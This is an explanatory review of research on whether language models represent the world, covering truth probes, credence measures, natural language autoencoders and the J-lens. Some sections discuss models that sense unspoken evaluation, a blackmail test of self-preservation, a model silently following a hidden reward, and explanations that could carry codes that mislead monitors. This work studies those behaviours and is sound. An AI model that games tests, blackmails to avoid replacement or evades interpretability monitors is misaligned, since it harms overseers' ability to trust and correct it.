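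In Patrick Butlin's version of the argument, a model's internal states get their function from training. Training on next-word prediction favours the most likely continuation even when it is false, so the states would have the function of tracking text, even if they happen to carry information about the world.

Othello-GPT learned to track the board by predicting tokens, but it is not a counterexample, because the moves in a game of Othello completely determine the board. A network therefore cannot get the moves right and the board wrong. Text does not determine the facts in this way, as the imagined case of Poland's new capital showed.

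Mollo and Millière (2023) reply in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that a model can acquire the right function in later training. They distinguish several meanings of "grounding". One is a link between words and the senses, which the octopus seems to lack. But connecting the word "football" to images of a football only links one representation to another, and doesn't explain how the images come to be about anything. Mollo and Millière think the kind of grounding that matters is whether a state refers to something in the world. They argue that training on human preferences can produce it, because such training favours internal states that contribute to factually accurate answers. If they are right, a camera or a robot body is neither necessary nor sufficient for representing the world.

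The main difficulty is that raters reward what they believe, whether or not it is true. Training that runs a program to check whether the model's code works would avoid this problem, but only for facts that a program can check. Even so, Mollo and Millière's reply seems to refute the claim that text-based models could not represent the world even in principle. Models also learn from more than the statistics of text, and it is partly an empirical question how much the extra training changes what their internal states are for.

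Other philosophers start from words instead of internal states. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that a model's words may refer to things the way a name does for someone who has picked it up but knows almost nothing about who or what it names. On this view, "Paris" refers to Paris because a chain of use leads back to the city, and a model could join that chain by learning from human text. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill point out that "perpetual motion machine" is meaningful although no such machine exists. They suggest that a concept's meaning comes from its relations to other concepts, and that text reveals many of these relations. Neither argument shows that a model has an internal state that tracks Paris.

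Williams thinks structural correspondence might provide such a state, if the model's success depends on matching the world and not just patterns of words. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found one candidate when they used linear probes to extract the locations of places and the dates of events from language models. Along some directions, the activation for an event lay between those for earlier and later events. But Li, Viégas and Wattenberg note that simple counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear model of geography. A network could preserve that pattern without learning anything more about the world.

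### Do different models converge on one reality?

If networks with different training represent things in the same way, the most likely explanation may be that they have all learned the structure of the same world. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and co-authors named this idea the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's view that a single reality lies behind appearances. They reported that models' representations become more alike as the models become more capable, even when one model processes images and another text. On a smaller scale, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and found that they learned very similar features of the board.

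Researchers can measure how alike two models' representations are by comparing each item's nearest neighbours. A researcher might list the ten photographs nearest to a given photograph in an image model, list the ten captions nearest to its caption in a language model, and count the matches. Other measures compare the similarities among all the items at once.

Gröger and colleagues argued in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) that some of the reported convergence is an artefact. Researchers often compare many pairs of layers and report the best match, and larger models have more layers, so they have more chances of a good match by luck. To estimate the effect of luck, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that the items no longer corresponded across the two models, then measured the remaining similarity. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*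 (2026) summarises their finding that, after this correction, global similarity largely stopped growing with model size, while agreement about which items are neighbours continued to grow. Gröger and colleagues call this more modest convergence Aristotelian.

The correction is disputed. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show that correcting the best match over many layers can by itself remove the growth in global similarity. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question.

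Shared architecture may also make models similar. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that untrained language models were more similar to one another than trained ones, scoring 0.864 and 0.612 respectively on a common global measure, so it is risky to infer from a high score that two models have learned the same thing. The finding does not explain why similarity would increase as models improve, which is the main evidence for the hypothesis.

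Even if the convergence is real, a shared reality is only one possible explanation for it. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on what the models are converging towards. Models that learn from the same internet pick up people's interests and mistakes as well as facts, so they could converge on a popular misconception. *The Concept of Representation in ML* argues that agreement between models cannot settle what their states represent, and that researchers need to look at what tasks each system uses those states for.

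### Looking for what a model holds true

A model can represent a claim without taking it to be true, as it must when it summarises a novel or explains a mistake. Researchers have therefore looked for an internal state that distinguishes what a model believes from what it merely considers. One method is to train a probe, called a truth probe, on statements that people have labelled true or false. If the probe also correctly classifies new statements, it may have found that state.

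Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested popular truth probes in 2024. According to Millière and Buckner, probes trained on a set of statements did worse than chance on the negations of those statements. This is more revealing than a score at chance. If a probe correctly classifies "Paris is the capital of France" as true and "Rome is the capital of France" as false but ignores the word "not", it will get the negations of both wrong. The probes may have been detecting something like whether a sentence resembled a simple statement from Wikipedia, which was a good guide to truth only in the training examples.

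*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards that an internal state should meet to count as a belief.

Accuracy requires the state to track the truth. Individual beliefs can be false, but a state that bore no relation to the truth in any area would hardly be belief. Coherence requires the model's attitudes to fit together. In the simplest case, the degrees of belief in a claim and its negation should add up to 1:

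p(P) + p(not P) = 1

Some probing methods search for states that satisfy conditions like this one. Herrmann and Levinstein expect many states to approximately satisfy them, even across a wide range of sentences. A state that tracked what most people believe, for example, could be highly coherent and fairly accurate without being the model's own belief.

Uniformity requires the same decoding method to work in different domains. If a probe trained on geography also worked for medicine and history, researchers would have some reason to trust it on subjects where they did not know the answers. The last standard, use, requires the model to rely on the state when it produces its output. Uniformity and coherence come in degrees, and Herrmann and Levinstein expect real models to meet them only partly. They also recognise that some accounts of belief do not require an internal representation, and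 their standards apply to the search for one. They argued that the methods available at the time did not meet these standards.

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) questions whether the probes caused the failure on negations, and suggests that success depends more on the language model. The researchers trained probes on positive statements about six topics and tested them on the corresponding negative ones. A probe counted as successful if it scored a random true statement above a random false one more than half the time. A probe that passed would not have the reversed pattern that Levinstein and Herrmann found, but it could still be wrong too often to rely on.

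*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an exact test of coherence for two statements and a conditional that links them. The test allows each to be true, false or neither, and checks whether a single set of probabilities could produce all of the model's answers. But as with Othello, local checks can miss a global failure, so a model can pass for every pair of statements and still be incoherent over the whole set. Suppose a model is certain that exactly one of A and B is true, exactly one of B and C, and exactly one of A and C. Each condition can hold by itself, but the three cannot hold together, because at least two of the three statements must be both true or both not true.

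### How confident is a model?

According to Millière and Buckner, Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street argue that none of the three main ways of measuring credences (degrees of belief) in language models is reliable.

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask the model how confident it is. But a model samples its answers randomly, so it can answer the same question with "90 per cent" one time and "70 per cent" another.

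Researchers can instead ask the same question many times and count how often the model gives each answer. The result then depends on the temperature, a setting that makes the sampling more or less random. If the odds of "yes" against "no" are r to 1 at a temperature of 1, then at temperature T they are

r^(1/T) to 1

If the odds of "yes" are 4 to 1 at a temperature of 1, the model will answer "yes" 80 per cent of the time. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 makes the odds 16 to 1, or 94 per cent, and raising it to 2 makes them 2 to 1, or 67 per cent. The user has changed the supposed credence without altering the network.

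A third method uses the probabilities that the network assigns to tokens before sampling. This avoids the randomness of sampling, but Keeling and Street see no way to get from the probability of a piece of text to a credence in what the text means. A model might begin the same answer with "Paris", "It's" or "The", and the probabilities of these openings depend partly on style. Adding up the probabilities of every wording of an answer would not remove the problem, since a model trained to predict text may give an answer a high probability because people often write it.

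Truth probes also produce probabilities, but these are not obviously the model's credences either. A probe learns to match labels people supplied, so an output of 0.7 reflects how well the activation separates true statements from false ones in the probe's training set. The probe could output 0.7 even when the model is certain about the statement or has no credence in it at all.

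## Can activations be translated into plain language?

A probe detects only the concept it was trained on. If a model's activations wrongly represent its user as Russian, a truth probe won't reveal this, and nobody would train a probe for Russian users without already suspecting the problem. Sparse autoencoders don't need a list of concepts in advance, but people still have to work out what each feature stands for. Several groups have therefore trained language models to describe activations in ordinary English.

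### Decoders that answer questions

In 2024, Pan and colleagues introduced LatentQA, the task of answering open-ended questions about a model's activations, and trained a decoder to do it. The decoder is a language model, and the model whose activations it reads is called the target. Training requires activations that researchers already know something about, so they take them from conversations that contain a known instruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give an example from the LatentQA dataset in which a user tells the assistant to construct a paradox about quantum mechanics in its next response. The decoder receives the target's activations from the conversation and is asked how the assistant engages the user. It learns to answer that the assistant presents logical paradoxes involving quantum mechanics.

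Early decoders were trained only for narrow tasks, such as explaining the features of sparse autoencoders or describing what a model had inferred about its user. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen et al., 2025) used more varied tasks to train general-purpose decoders called activation oracles. The tasks included answering questions about hidden instructions, yes-or-no classification, and predicting the words just before or after the point where the activation was recorded.

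To use an oracle, a researcher inserts an activation into the oracle's residual stream and asks a question in words. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes asking an oracle whether a model believes it is "in evaluation or in deployment", then comparing the scores the oracle gives to the two answers. The experimenters also ask the question with the options reversed, in case the oracle favours whichever comes last.

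The training data limit what such a decoder can be trusted to do. Researchers know which instruction they put in a prompt, but they don't know whether a model has internally flagged the prompt as a possible trick, so they can't write training examples for that case. They have to hope that a decoder trained on known cases will also work on unknown ones. The wording of a question can also influence the decoder's answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained some oracles on the LatentQA data and found that simple rewordings of a question shifted the oracles' scores by about 10 per cent in either direction. When they asked one oracle about a model's answer to a query on bypassing electronic locks, it produced a made-up and unrelated explanation about how memorable a brand name was.

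### How a natural language autoencoder works

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) doesn't need questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic published the method in May 2026, and Slava Chalnev independently developed a closely related one. An NLA converts an activation into a passage of English and then tries to rebuild the activation from that passage. A sparse autoencoder works similarly but uses a list of feature strengths instead of English.

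An NLA consists of two modified copies of the target model. The verbalizer receives a prompt asking it to describe a vector, with the activation inserted where the vector for a word would normally go. It then produces a few short paragraphs, called an explanation. The reconstructor receives only the explanation. It has the same layers as the target up to the one where the activation was recorded, and a final learned step converts its own activation at the last token into a guess at the original. If h is the original activation, z the explanation and R(z) the reconstructor's guess, training tries to minimise the average of

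loss = ‖h − R(z)‖²

The copies can't do this at first, because the verbalizer has never received an activation in place of a word and produces nonsense. Training begins with a warm start. The researchers cut off passages at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to list what a language model must be "thinking about" there to predict the next words. Claude's answers are mostly summaries of the passage. The verbalizer learns to produce the summary from the activation at the cut-off point, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary.

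The main stage of training uses reinforcement learning, because the verbalizer picks its words at random according to their probabilities, which makes it hard to work backwards from the error to the verbalizer's weights. The verbalizer writes several explanations of the same activation, each explanation receives the reward −‖h − R(z)‖², and training makes those with higher rewards more likely. At the same time, the reconstructor learns from these explanations to reconstruct the activation more accurately. A penalty also discourages the verbalizer from drifting too far from the style it learned in the warm start.

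Researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − R(z)‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always outputs the average scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. If activations have an average squared distance of 0.5 from h̄ and 0.15 from their reconstructions, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. For NLAs trained on three Claude models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues typically got 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end of training.

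An NLA produces about 500 tokens for each activation, so applying one to every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens takes too much compute to be practical.

### A good reconstruction does not require a true explanation

The loss doesn't require the explanation to be true or even readable. In some early runs without a warm start, the text became garbled while the FVE kept rising. The verbalizer could also reduce the loss by quoting the input instead of describing how the model interprets it. NLAs do sometimes quote sentences word for word, although explanations are too short to hold all of a long input.

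In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that reconstruction rewards a description for identifying the right activation, regardless of what else it claims. They imagine an explanation that links an activation to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor might need only those words to recover the activation. If so, replacing the part about bad news with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class might hardly change the score.

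Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves a more general point. Let V(h) be the verbalizer's explanation of h, and let σ be a code that replaces every possible text with a different one, never using the same replacement twice. If we encode each explanation and have the reconstructor decode it first, the result is

R(σ⁻¹(σ(V(h)))) = R(V(h))

The reconstruction is exactly as good as before, but someone who takes the encoded text at face value could be completely misled. So even a perfect reconstruction score can't guarantee that readers will learn the truth from an explanation. Training might still produce truthful explanations, but experiments would have to test whether it does.

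In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, Zhang and Turner (2026) trained NLAs on the small model Qwen2.5-7B, including one whose warm-start summaries Claude had rewritten to make every statement false. This NLA reached a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.68, almost as high as the 0.70 of a normally trained one. Another Claude model judged only 0.7 per cent of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6 per cent for the normal NLA. Reinforcement learning had reduced the normal NLA's share of plausible claims to that level from 21 per cent after the warm start.

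Zhang and Turner suggest that a small amount of correct information may be enough for a good reconstruction. Claude usually quoted the last words of the passage correctly even when told to write falsehoods. An NLA trained only on the final paragraph of each summary reached 0.67.

In a more encouraging experiment, they ended every warm-start summary with the statement that Carthage must be destroyed, and the verbalizer learned to repeat it. Reinforcement learning removed the sentence within 100 steps, presumably because a sentence that is the same for every activation doesn't help reconstruct any of them. Training therefore seems to remove useless statements fairly well, but false statements can survive if they vary with the activation in a way the reconstructor can use.

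### Two explanations that researchers could check

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a prompt that mentioned vodka. The explanations of its activations already referred to Russian at tokens before "vodka", and the model still answered in Russian when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the drink to champagne. They then examined five transcripts in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. In each, the explanations mentioned the reply's language well before the model used it, and almost never mentioned other foreign languages.

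The researchers suspected that the training data included foreign-language conversations in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response. A model trained on these would learn to look for subtle signs of a user's "real" language. The researchers searched the data and found such examples. Because these examples existed independently of the NLA's output, they are good evidence that its explanations had pointed in the right direction, but they don't show that the individual statements in the explanations were true.

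The other case tested an explanation by intervention. The system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Claude Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number, such as 42, without mentioning the reward. Without that line, it always gave an odd number. The NLA's explanations mentioned the reward for even numbers and the possibility that the prompt was a test.

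The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in an explanation, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and calculated the difference:

Δ = R(edited explanation) − R(original explanation)

They averaged this difference over five explanations of the same activation and added the average to the model's residual stream at only the token that closed the line of code. The model became much more likely to give an odd number, as the user had asked, and a random vector had less effect. In a similar experiment on rhyming, the edited explanation contained the word the researchers wanted the model to produce, but here the edit changed only the part about the reward.

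Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the explanation captures the model's belief about its situation. Šekrst and Geld prefer a weaker reading, in which the added vector works much like a new prompt announcing a penalty for even numbers. The experiment would then show that the altered state affects the choice, but not whether that state is a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers. The weaker reading seems safer, especially because Δ comes entirely from the reconstructor. The experiment shows that the reconstructor can turn a sentence about penalties into a vector with the right effect, which is only indirect evidence that the verbalizer described the original activation correctly.

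The model's preference for even numbers depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

### Invented details and hidden codes

Many statements in NLA explanations are about the input, so researchers can check them against the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 produced the false claim that the text referred to a chronicle called the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. According to Zhang and Turner, 64 per cent of this NLA's claims about the theme of a text were plausible, compared with 28 per cent of claims about particular people or things and 24 per cent of claims about details. Even the false claims were usually related to the subject of the text.

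Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also applied the NLA to the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims which recurred across several tokens were more likely to be true, so they look for recurring themes rather than relying on single statements. But they tested these rules only on claims about the input, where the answers were known, and they may not hold for claims about what the model is thinking.

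The reconstructor helps a little in telling true claims from false ones. Deleting a true claim from an explanation damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, though this difference might have been expected to gradually eliminate them.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the verbalizer and reconstructor had developed a code that people could not read. If the wording or the order of the paragraphs carried such a code, changing them should ruin the reconstruction. They paraphrased explanations, shuffled their parts and translated them into French, and the FVE fell only slightly. Summarising the explanations lowered it much more, but a summary also removes ordinary information.

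These tests make an elaborate code unlikely, but they don't show that the reconstructor relies on the specific claims a person would notice. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, replaced such claims with false ones, one at a time, using a publicly released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The reconstruction clearly depended on only about 2 per cent of 1,517 claims. This is a lower bound, because a related test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28 per cent of the time. Still, the result suggests that the score mostly reflects the gist of the input. Dingeto also found that private codes did develop in an artificial setting where the truth was known exactly. The reconstructor there depended on certain false statements, while a separately trained reconstructor mostly did not depend on them.

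Denamganaï swapped the reconstructors in released NLAs for two models. For Qwen2.5-7B, a reconstructor from a different NLA was at least as good as the original at using the explanations to tell true accounts from false ones. For Gemma-3-12B, the original reconstructor did better in one version of the test, so the explanations may rely partly on conventions that other reconstructors can't decode.

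One remedy is to reward true claims directly. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, added a short final stage of training that rewarded claims another language model could verify and penalised claims it could show to be false. This made the explanations substantially more accurate about the input, but applying the reward throughout training made them vague and full of hedges. The reward also can't directly correct claims about a model's thoughts, because the judging model can't check them.

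### Measuring unspoken suspicion of a test

Developers use simulated situations to test whether a model will do dangerous things. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model learns that an engineer who plans to replace it is having an affair, which gives it an opportunity for blackmail. If the model behaves well only because it suspects a test, its good behaviour is little evidence of what it would do otherwise. Models sometimes write down this suspicion. In a transcript where Claude Opus 4.6 had not, an NLA explanation included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

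To measure how common this is, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and produced an explanation for each token. A language model then judged whether each explanation referred to a test, and they flagged a transcript if at least one did. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the language model 97 per cent of the time.

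Flagging a transcript on one explanation out of 50 makes the measure sensitive to rare mistakes. If the grader or the NLA wrongly indicated a test at a fraction p of tokens, and these errors were independent, the chance of wrongly flagging a transcript would be

1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰

An error rate of 0.1 per cent would flag about 5 per cent of transcripts, and one of 1 per cent would flag about 40 per cent. The researchers therefore also had to apply the measure to ordinary use, where they flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Both were conversations about designing evaluations. The rate exceeded 5 per cent on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those the model never mentioned a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports rates of 16 per cent on a test of destructive actions while coding, 26 per cent on the programming benchmark SWE-bench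 Verified, and under 1 per cent in ordinary conversations on claude.ai.

Nobody can directly observe whether the model believes it is being tested, so the researchers had no correct answer to compare these rates with. They checked whether the rates changed as expected. Adding a vector that represents being tested raised the rates on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered them. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like real requests. The rates fell or stayed the same, though several of the differences were small enough to be chance.

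These checks show that the measure tracks some difference between tests and ordinary use. Šekrst and Geld object that this difference could be the artificial style of the prompt or the format of a benchmark, rather than a belief about being tested. The grader's examples give this objection some support, since it counted an explanation that mentioned a "GPQA-style question" as a sign of awareness (GPQA is a benchmark of difficult science questions). A model may represent the concept of a test without believing that it is in one, just as it can represent earthquakes without believing that one has happened.

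The rates also don't measure how confident the model is. On the blackmail test, the NLA flagged fewer transcripts than the number in which the model expressed suspicion in writing. Random sampling often missed the short passages where it did so, and even the explanations of neighbouring tokens didn't mention the suspicion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions.

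Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two reasons to prefer an NLA over the simpler method of asking the model afterwards whether it had been in a test. A model that rereads the whole transcript may notice clues it had overlooked when acting, and a deceptive model may lie. But *Prediction, Explanation, or Over-interpretation?* found failures in all the approaches it compared. Models sometimes failed to recognise the situation when asked, decoders that answer questions could respond to the wrong source, and NLA explanations sometimes contained no clue about it.

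### Is the verbalizer reading or guessing?

A verbalizer is a language model with its own knowledge of the world. If an activation shows that the input is a strange story about blackmail, the verbalizer might infer that any reader would suspect a test, and describe that suspicion whether or not the target model has it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that this could happen, but think it is less likely than with a follow-up question because the verbalizer receives only one activation instead of the whole text.

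*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) gives good evidence that question-answering decoders can guess. It tested them on facts such as the currency of a country mentioned in the input. A decoder trained on LatentQA data answered 64 per cent of the questions correctly from a Llama model's activations, and the Llama model also got 64 per cent when given only the original text and the question. With a Ministral model, the decoder got 61 per cent, while the model given only the text and question got 68 per cent. In another experiment, the decoder had knowledge that the target model lacked, and it often used that knowledge to answer. High scores on such questions therefore don't show that a decoder has found anything in an activation beyond the input.

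A better test uses information that isn't in the input. *Models are blind outside the J space* added vectors for 24 concepts, such as elephants, betrayal and justice, to a model's activations. The NLA named all 24, while random vectors produced nothing. When the NLA was falsely told that the vector for France meant "ocean", its explanation was still about France. So an NLA can read at least some content from an activation without help from the surrounding text. However, a single concept added on purpose is probably easier to read than a suspicion that arises naturally among many other things.

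Bazzani and Mossing looked for information that a model holds but can't readily express in its answers. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge the age of a blog's author, the period in which a book was written, or the native language of an essay's writer. For almost every wording of the question, the model was more accurate when given NLA explanations of a few activations than when given the document itself. The explanations apparently exposed information that the model doesn't normally use in its answers. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, did much better from the documents alone, so the advantage may shrink as models get better at expressing the information they hold.

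Denamganaï tested whether NLA explanations help a reader tell true descriptions of a conversation from false ones. For each of 96 conversations with Qwen2.5-7B, a language model wrote a short true description and several false versions that differed in one or two claims. Another model then tried to pick the true one. Its score was scaled so that 0 per cent matched its performance with an unrelated explanation and 100 per cent was perfect. It scored only about 12 per cent when it read the NLA explanation, compared with 92 to 100 per cent when it read the conversation. For Gemma-3-12B, it scored about 25 per cent with the explanations. The explanations were much better for identifying which conversation an activation came from, as one would expect if they mostly convey the conversation's gist.

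Readers can get facts like these from the conversation itself, without an NLA. Denamganaï therefore also tested something the transcript does not settle, which is whether a hint caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question. Running the model again without the hint gave the correct label. In the comparison cases, the same kind of hint pointed to the answer the model would have given anyway. A linear probe on the activation distinguished the two kinds of case fairly well. Given one of each, it ranked them correctly about 73 per cent of the time for Qwen and 76 to 87 per cent for Gemma. But none of the 465 NLA explanations for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint.

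The explanations came from only one point in each transcript, just before the answer, so the NLA might have mentioned the hint elsewhere. In jaisood's *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, explanations did mention an influence on the model, but not whether it had changed the outcome. Bazzani and Mossing found that neither longer training nor their improvements helped an NLA show whether a hint had caused a wrong answer. They suggest activations may contain little information about what a model would have done otherwise. Denamganaï's probe suggests that activations do contain some of this information, at least in the models tested, and that the verbalizer leaves it out.

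Longer training may not fix such omissions. In Bazzani and Mossing's experiments, every test score improved during the first 100 training steps, but some then declined even as reconstruction kept improving. For example, the explanations became less useful for judging when a book was written. A fact that is important to an investigator may contribute little to the numbers that the reconstructor has to reproduce.

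Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend treating explanations as hypotheses and checking them by other means, as they did with the Russian replies. Šekrst and Geld reply that this advice works best where it is least needed. Investigators can search training data for mistranslated prompts, but they have no comparable record of whether a model is secretly pursuing a goal. They can, however, plant a goal in a model and see whether an NLA reveals it, or rerun a model without a suspected influence, as Denamganaï did. Success in these tests would give some reason to trust an NLA on a model whose goals nobody chose, if natural goals leave traces similar to those of planted goals.

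## Which internal states can a model report and reason with?

Bazzani and Mossing's results suggest that a model's activations contain information that the model can't readily express. Other states must be easier to put into words, since the model answers questions. To find them, researchers can take each word in the vocabulary and look for the internal states that make the model more likely to say it.

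### The logit lens

A language model gets its final token scores, or logits, by multiplying the last layer's activation by a fixed table of weights, W. The logit lens performs the same step on an activation h from an earlier layer, as if the layers in between did not exist:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W norm(h))

Here norm rescales the activation and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Sorting the probabilities ranks the tokens, and this requires no labelled examples or extra training.

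The logit lens works only if a direction means the same thing in a middle layer as in the last one. Layers add to the residual stream instead of replacing it, so this is roughly true near the end of the model but much less so earlier. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt that a model could complete with "red" only by working out that it was about Mars. The logit lens listed "Mars" and "red" in the later layers, but meaningless fragments such as "vah" and "valea" in earlier ones.

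The tuned lens adds a correction for each layer, trained to make the list match the model's eventual output. It predicts that output well but tends to hide the intermediate steps. On the same prompt, it ranked "red" first starting at a layer only 38 per cent of the way through the model.

### The J-lens

Gurnee and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in July 2026. It also corrects for the missing layers, but by measuring what they do to a small change. Suppose we raise one number in a middle-layer activation by 0.01, and one number in the final activation rises by 0.03 as a result. The ratio is 3. A Jacobian is a table of such ratios, one for every pair of numbers. The J-lens uses an average Jacobian for each layer n:

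Jₙ = average of ∂z(t′) / ∂hₙ(t)

where hₙ(t) is the activation at layer n and token position t, and z(t′) is the final activation at position t′. The average covers every position t, every t′ that is the same as t or later, and a thousand passages of ordinary text. To read an activation, we apply this table and then the model's usual last step:

J-lens(hₙ) = softmax(W norm(Jₙhₙ))

The result is a ranked list of the words that the activation, on average, makes the model more likely to say. The logit lens is the special case in which Jₙ leaves the activation unchanged.

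Including later positions matters because a model often retrieves information before using it. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic, Neel Nanda gives the example "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The model already retrieves "basketball" at the word "Jordan", where it would be a very unlikely next word.

The averaging separates what a state stands for from what the model is doing with it in a particular passage. For example, strengthening a state that stands for spiders may make "eight" more likely in a question about legs and "silk" more likely in a question about webs. Over many passages these effects mostly average out, while the tendency to say "spider" remains. The method needs fewer than a thousand passages. With only ten, the J-lens beat the other two lenses at finding steps that the researchers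 knew a model had to take.

### The J-space

The J-lens gives each word in the vocabulary its own direction at each layer. There are more words than dimensions, so with enough of these directions we could build practically any activation, and the list of words would tell us nothing. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few at a time. They write an activation as

h = c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + cₖvₖ + r

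where the v's are word directions, the c's are positive strengths, k is usually no more than 25, and r is whatever is left over. The J-space consists of the activations that need no remainder. A sparse autoencoder breaks up activations in a similar way, but it has to learn its list of directions, whereas the vocabulary supplies this one.

In practice the remainder is most of the activation. The J-space part never accounted for more than about 10 per cent of the variance.

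Some of the researchers' findings follow from how they chose the directions. Moving an activation along the "soccer" direction should make a model more likely to say "soccer", because the method picks the direction for that effect. But the method doesn't guarantee that the model also uses this direction in reasoning it never writes down. It also doesn't guarantee that the much larger remainder of the activation, which may carry the same information, would be worse at controlling what the model says.

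### Changing the sport a model has thought of

Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a swap between two word directions. The experimenters measured how far an activation lay along each direction, exchanged the two amounts, and left everything else unchanged. If the directions for soccer and rugby were (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the swap would turn an activation of (5, 1, 2) into (1, 5, 2).

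Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers asked a model to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" was prominent in the J-lens list, and the model said "Soccer". When the researchers swapped the "Soccer" direction with the "Rugby" direction, the model said "Rugby". The paper correctly points out that editing a passive record of a decision made elsewhere would not have changed the answer. But the result is also close to what one would predict from how the directions were constructed.

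In a second, more informative version of the experiment, the researchers found a vector for each concept without using the J-lens. They recorded the model's activation after a prompt of the form "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average for a hundred other concepts. They split this vector into a J-space part, built from 16 word directions, and the rest. The J-space part typically accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the vector's variance. To make the comparison fair, they scaled all the changes to the same size.

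| What the experimenters swapped | Trials in which the new item entered the model's five likeliest answers |
|---|---|
| Pure J-lens directions | 88 per cent |
| J-space part of the concept vector | 59 per cent |
| The rest of the concept vector | 5 per cent |

Even the 5 per cent seems to depend on the J-space. When the researchers held the relevant J-space strengths at their original values, so that later layers could not write the new concept back into it, swapping the rest had no effect. A probe trained on the rest might well identify the concept, even though the model could hardly use it to name the concept.

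### Steps that never reach the page

The researchers also told the model to work out 3² − 2 while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the J-lens list contained "arithmetic" in earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven". In the last few layers, the list switched to the next piece of the word being copied. The model wrote only the sentence about the painting.

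Such instructions give less control than this example suggests. Mentioning a topic or sum in the prompt, without asking the model to think about it, had nearly as much effect as asking. When the model was told not to think about something, it appeared in the J-space about as often as when it was only mentioned, much as people told not to think of a white bear tend to think of one. But describing the topic as irrelevant to the task made it appear there much less often, so priming doesn't explain the whole effect.

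To show that the model uses such intermediate steps, the researchers had to change them. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers "8", and "spider" appears in the J-lens list although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changes the answer to "6". On 50 prompts with such a hidden step, random swaps produced the matching new answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

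The swap might have changed the answer directly, if the "spider" direction already contained some of "8". In that case, swapping the hidden step ("spider") and swapping the answer ("8") should have worked at the same depth. But swapping the hidden step worked about 17 per cent earlier than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model had not yet computed the answer at that point.

A model can also use one J-space direction to answer several kinds of question. In Anthropic's example, the same swap of "France" for "China" changes a model's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency. Across countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps gave the expected answer at normal strength, and 101 did at double strength. At normal strength, swaps of countries worked in 42 of 48 cases, while swaps of numbers never worked. The model may handle small numbers outside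 the J-space, or the J-lens may have found the wrong directions for them.

### French answers, Spanish prose

A model can also use information without going through the J-space. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish, then replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space at the question that followed. The model said the passage was in French, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language, and gave "Bonjour" instead of "Hola" as the word for "hello". But when asked to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish, and it could still detect an inserted French sentence. The pattern held across eight passages.

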